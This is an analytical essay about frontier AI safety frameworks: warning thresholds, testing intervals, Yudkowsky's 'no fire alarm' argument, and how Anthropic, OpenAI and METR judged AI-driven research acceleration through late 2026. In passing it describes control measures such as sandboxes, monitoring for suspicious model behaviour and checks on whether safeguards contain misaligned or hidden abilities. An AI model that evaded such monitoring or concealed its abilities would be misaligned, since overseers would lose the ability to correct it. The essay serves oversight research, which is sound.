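Suppose a company decides that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and sets its warning level at 50 hours. In January its best model reaches 49 hours, so there is no warning. By July its newest model reaches about 156 hours. The company's models have passed both the warning level and the danger threshold between tests, even though it tested on schedule and every test was accurate.

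To catch a model before it reaches the threshold, the warning level has to be below 1/3.2, or about 31%, of the threshold. This still leaves no time to do anything about it. If safeguards take *P* months to build, the warning level has to be at most

threshold × 2^(−(*I* + *P*)/*T*).

The table gives the highest safe warning level as a share of the threshold, for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Time between tests | No preparation needed | 6 months to prepare | 12 months to prepare |
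|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 months | 56% | 18% | 6% |
| 6 months | 31% | 10% | 3% |

Testing more often helps most when the safeguards are ready in advance. If they take a year to build, even a company that tests monthly must set its warning level at about a twelfth of the threshold.

A very low warning level can also be hard to interpret. If the threshold is a month-long project of 160 working hours, 3% of it is a task of about five hours. The two are so different that success on the shorter task is weak evidence of how a model will handle the longer one. A wider margin therefore makes the assumption about time safer but the warning less informative. The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but a company that releases a much larger model may see a year's growth at once.

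Anthropic built a margin of this kind into version 1.0. It designed its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still six times below the level of concern, and ran them at every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test would be only a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern at the next. At a growth rate of 35-fold a year, effective compute increases by that much in about six weeks. (Anthropic also tested every three months, which would have caught a model growing at this pace somewhat sooner.) Six weeks may have been enough to finish the tests, and the company planned to pause if it needed longer.

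Version 2.0 removed the fixed margin. Anthropic wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the maximum wait between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to develop better tests. Both decisions are understandable, but at the pace of late 2026, six months is long enough for nearly two doublings.

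### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Early warning tests rely on the assumption that people will recognise a warning when it comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, disputed that assumption in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

The essay begins with an experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. People judged whether there was an emergency by watching one another, and everyone saw the others looking calm.

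Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm provides evidence of a fire and also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks general AI will have no equivalent. He expects impressive results to appear as warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

Experts would not give the warning either, because the people closest to a breakthrough can badly misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers flew. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The forecast held only narrowly, since programs reached 90.1% in late 2019. The hesitation supports Yudkowsky's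 point better than the answer does, because researchers who confidently put general AI decades away could not easily say what they expected to see before it.

One reply is that people often act on a danger without any single alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argued in 2021 that fire alarms work partly by giving people an excuse to leave without seeming frightened, and that other things can provide the same excuse. A public statement by respected researchers could do this, or a survey showing how many of them are worried. Partial signals like these could build up until acting on them feels normal.

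Another reply is that companies can create an alarm by agreeing in advance what a dangerous result looks like, which settles the argument about its meaning before it arrives. Anthropic expected its thresholds to work this way, creating agreement about the risks and persuading governments and other companies to act. In 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened, because its own uncertainty about whether models had crossed a threshold made "a weak external case" for action by others. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since Anthropic had written the definition itself and had full access to the models, but still could not say whether they had crossed the threshold.

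A company can act without a clear signal of danger if it has set its burden of proof beforehand. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, while the evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous. The lack of a clear signal is a much greater obstacle to action across organisations, because nobody can impose such a rule on all of them.

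### Designs that rely less on order

By testing for each danger separately, a company can avoid some assumptions about order, such as whether AI will become good at biology, hacking or AI research first. This matters because the order has surprised people who thought about it carefully. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, perhaps because it thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About six months later, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, and the designation was for cybersecurity.

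Separate tests cost more, and somebody has to think of each danger before anyone can test for it. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat, which is much harder than reporting a score. Direct tests are also slow, as the laboratory trial showed. No test of the worst dangers can be fully direct. Researchers cannot let a model help start an epidemic, so they test its help with harmless steps and still have to reason from *W* to *D*, though the gap is smaller.

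Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so reporting does not depend on a model crossing a threshold. Each report covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If the company finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses models' possible hidden abilities and the chance that the company's safeguards would contain misaligned behaviour. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

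When progress is fast, reports published on a fixed schedule can go out of date before the next one appears. Each report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so with six months between reports, a reader's information may be seven months old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ability could have grown almost fourfold in that time. The 30-day rule helps only if the company notices that a new model is much riskier.

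Reports also don't force a company to stop, since it can publish the finding that its models are dangerous and carry on if it explains why. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if a report on a model past the AI research threshold withholds information that matters to the conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, asks for a review. Wider review would make the reports more trustworthy, but reviewers need time and access, and waiting for them would delay the company's decisions.

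A third design applies safeguards at every stage of a model's life, so that some are in place before anyone knows what the model can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, follows this design. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are computer environments with restricted outside access. When employees start to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse when it releases the model to the public.

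This helps when a dangerous ability appears during training, before any scheduled test, but a company pays for it even when the model turns out to be harmless. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A company still has to measure abilities, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a successor that is better at finding security flaws.

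## What happened as models neared the AI research thresholds

Between May 2025 and November 2026, models from the leading AI companies reached several thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, or came so close that the companies could no longer rule out that they had. We can therefore compare the order the companies planned for with the actual order, and see how much time the warnings left.

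### Biology and hacking came before AI research

The first safeguards to take effect concerned biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and treated it as High capability in biology. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that their models could help a novice build a weapon.

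| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could not rule out the first threshold in May 2025 | No threshold in its current policy | Declared the threshold met in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | High from July 2025 | High from February 2026, Critical by September | Still below High in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alert level reached in August 2025 | Alert level reached by June 2025 | Critical level not reached by November 2025 |

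At all three companies biology came before AI research, and so did hacking at the two that have a threshold for it.

This is roughly the order Anthropic guessed in 2023, when it put catastrophic misuse at ASL-3 and powerful help with AI research at ASL-4. But it also expected models to pass one complete level before reaching the next, and they did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two biological thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Ten weeks later, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met. By Anthropic's judgements, models therefore reached the AI research threshold after the first biological threshold but before the second.

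The order also depends on where each company set its thresholds. Helping one novice follow a known method is a much smaller achievement than doubling the pace of a whole company's research. If Anthropic had set its AI research threshold at "saves each engineer an hour a day", models might have reached it first. So the order in which models reached the thresholds doesn't establish that AI research is harder for machines than biology.

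Getting the order right did not ensure that the safeguards worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons but did not run them on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

### The early warning tests ran out

Anthropic had planned to use tests of AI research ability that a model would have to pass long before it was dangerous. By 2026 its models were passing them, and the company had to look for other evidence.

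In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, partly because of a survey of its own employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the rating, because other tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had reported the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence.

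METR also found that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Six months later, Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of such acceleration.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these tests, too, could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still saw weaknesses; for instance, the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

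Measuring productivity by counting output was no easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

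### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company held this view "with noticeably less conviction" because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

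The main evidence was now about Anthropic's own work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The factor of two mattered because doubling the pace of AI progress is one of the two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic had also updated that threshold, effective 8 July, a week before the report's coverage period ended.

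Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, while the public version showed only that it was below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

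### What METR found

On 5 November METR published two documents. In its review of the Risk Report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

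A model can cross an AI research threshold while risk remains low. The threshold marks the point where AI progress may start to accelerate itself, so that dangerous abilities could arrive quickly even if no current model has them.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was broader. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

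The part of this evidence that outsiders can follow comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Brinsa reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The size of a "point" on the index also depends on assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, and using that period as the baseline makes the acceleration look larger.

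Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models continue along the faster line, which rules out a single jump in spring 2026 followed by a return to the old pace. The public models alone would be consistent with that explanation. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, made without the newest of the unreleased models, was about 1.7.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had listed other possible causes, such as companies catching up with one another, more computing power, and new kinds of training. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest. It estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is a subjective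 judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure of their own.

Much of this is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, since rivals would want a recipe for faster AI research. But the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement, and some of the qualifications were soon lost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the article's opening summary omitted METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

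### Why a doubled pace is hard to see

Evaluators can find out in a day whether a model can write a virus-scanning program, but a change in the pace of progress takes much longer to detect. Suppose an index used to rise by one point a month and now rises by two, and each model's score is uncertain by about three points. After two months, the newest model is only two points above the old trend, which could easily be measurement error. After six months it is six points above, and the change is fairly clear. The research behind that score happened even earlier, because a company has to make its discoveries before it can train a model that uses them.

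Even a clear doubling would not settle whether Anthropic has met its threshold. Anthropic requires the pace to be twice what it would expect without significant help from AI, as well as twice the fastest sustained pace of the past. METR's figures suggest how far apart these two comparisons can be. Suppose that the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then contributed 0.72, so without it the pace would have been 1.18, and

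1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

On this reading, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, well short of the threshold of two. But the evidence is also consistent with a new pace of 3, the top of METR's range. The same calculation would then give 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1, which would meet the threshold.

Cotra (2026) read the same report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra also explains why doubling the pace would be a much bigger change than it sounds.

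In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour. AI would therefore have to make researchers nine times as fast to make software progress three times as fast.

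Cotra estimates that the required speedup was between four and nine times when the acceleration began, allowing for uncertainty. It would be perhaps ten times by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The agreement is striking, but staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends heavily on how well thought can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, the estimate for American manufacturing, labour would have to become about 26 times faster, rather than nine, to triple the pace of research. The employees' figure would then be too low to explain a doubled pace.

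### What companies could measure instead

In March 2026, before most of these events, Chan, Padarath and colleagues argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks were a poor guide to how far companies had automated AI research. Benchmarks mostly covered software engineering, not choosing what to study, and they did not show whether people could still supervise the work. The paper proposed more than a dozen measurements, and the table lists five of them with a weakness of each.

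| Measurement | What it could show | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research tasks | Whether AI is able to do the work | A company may not use the ability, and the best models outgrow the tests |
| Randomised trials with and without AI | How much faster people finish a task | Experiments may still wait for chips |
| Staff surveys | Whether people feel faster | People judge their own speed badly |
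| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing work to checking it | A reorganisation could have the same effect |
| Share of spending that goes to capital | Whether chips are replacing salaries | It also rises when a company trains larger models |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measurements together because each can make up for another's weakness. If AI made more of a company's important decisions while people found more defects in AI's work, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

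They also separate the pace of research from what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if progress doesn't accelerate, for example if AI produces more code than people can review. It can also shrink, since AI agents leave detailed records that other AI systems can check. Anthropic's threshold concerns whether AI can replace its researchers and how fast AI progresses, not how well people supervise the work, so a company could lose track of its research without crossing the threshold.

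Anthropic shared evidence with METR on several of these measurements, including benchmarks, staff reports and computing power use. Randomised trials would have helped most with the disputed speedup of individual researchers, but they would not have measured the speedup of the whole company. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting commercially sensitive figures confidentially to auditors or governments, which would keep the data from rivals but would not let the public check the conclusions.

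### The November filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and the clearest statements about its threshold appeared in its prospectus, a document that describes a company's business and risks to investors. Zinner compares the three versions.

In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". In the first amendment, on 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research.

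Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the same day, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

In a second amendment a day later, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

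| Published | Document | Conclusion | What the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | AI's speedup is below two | Research up to 15 July |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The threshold may be met imminently | The near future |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models had plausibly crossed the threshold | The models of 15 July |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model has not met the threshold | One model |
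| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The threshold is met | Expected models and the overall pace |

These statements can all be true because a system card assesses a single model, while a pace describes a series of models and the company that builds them. Anthropic can also meet the threshold before it has observed a doubling, because an expected doubling counts.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 fits this reading. METR (2026) found that an early version was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR made these observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release.

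The statements are consistent, but they are not easy to interpret. Someone who read only the system card would have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold, a day before it declared otherwise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) heads the section on this part of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The complaint has some merit, because the card focuses on a single model when the trend mattered more. Anthropic did write in the card that it planned to publish more about that trend soon.

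The forecast is not public. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not share. Zinner looked for a separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none.

### What the companies then did

In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic therefore did not have to stop anything in November, and it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

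The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold. The most distinctive item is an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one independent expert.

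These plans fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. It asks developers for a strong argument that neither thieves backed by a powerful state nor insiders, including the chief executive, could misuse their models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. The proposed laws would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

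Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, which aims to make models more capable. This gives the company time to examine a model before the model helps build its successor.

The 14-day wait before researchers can use a new model slows research only slightly. If a company finishes a new model every 60 days, its researchers have the newest one for 46 days and use the previous one for the other 14. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days. The wait is also short for evaluating a model. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests and look for obvious misbehaviour, but probably not to find out how much a model will accelerate research.

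OpenAI was responding to its Critical designation for cybersecurity, but the stage-by-stage safeguards it described in November would also apply to a model that did AI research.

### Whether the warning came early enough

There is a good case that the threshold worked as an early warning, because the warning came while models were still fairly safe. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when its newest public model still seemed far from replacing its researchers. METR, which had seen much more of the evidence than the public, agreed that the risk from the July models was low. The August report had already put the speedup near the threshold, three months before the declaration.

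The first argument against is that the declaration may have come 118 days late, since METR finds it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. At the pace of late 2026, time horizons more than double in that time. Anthropic has admitted to missing an acceleration before, and outside forecasters did no better. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI acceleration, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which would leave very little time for legislation.

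The warning therefore came early enough for measures that take weeks, such as better records of what AI does inside the company, closer monitoring and a waiting period, but too late for protection against theft by the most capable states. According to the RAND report that Anthropic cited in February, such protection is currently impossible. A company would have to start working on it years before it was needed, when the evidence for the threshold was much weaker.

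An earlier, simpler threshold could have helped. In its July policy revision, Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are easier to measure and call for less demanding safeguards. For example, it could have tied the first stage of its monitoring to the share of code that Claude writes, which the company could count daily and which was already large by August.
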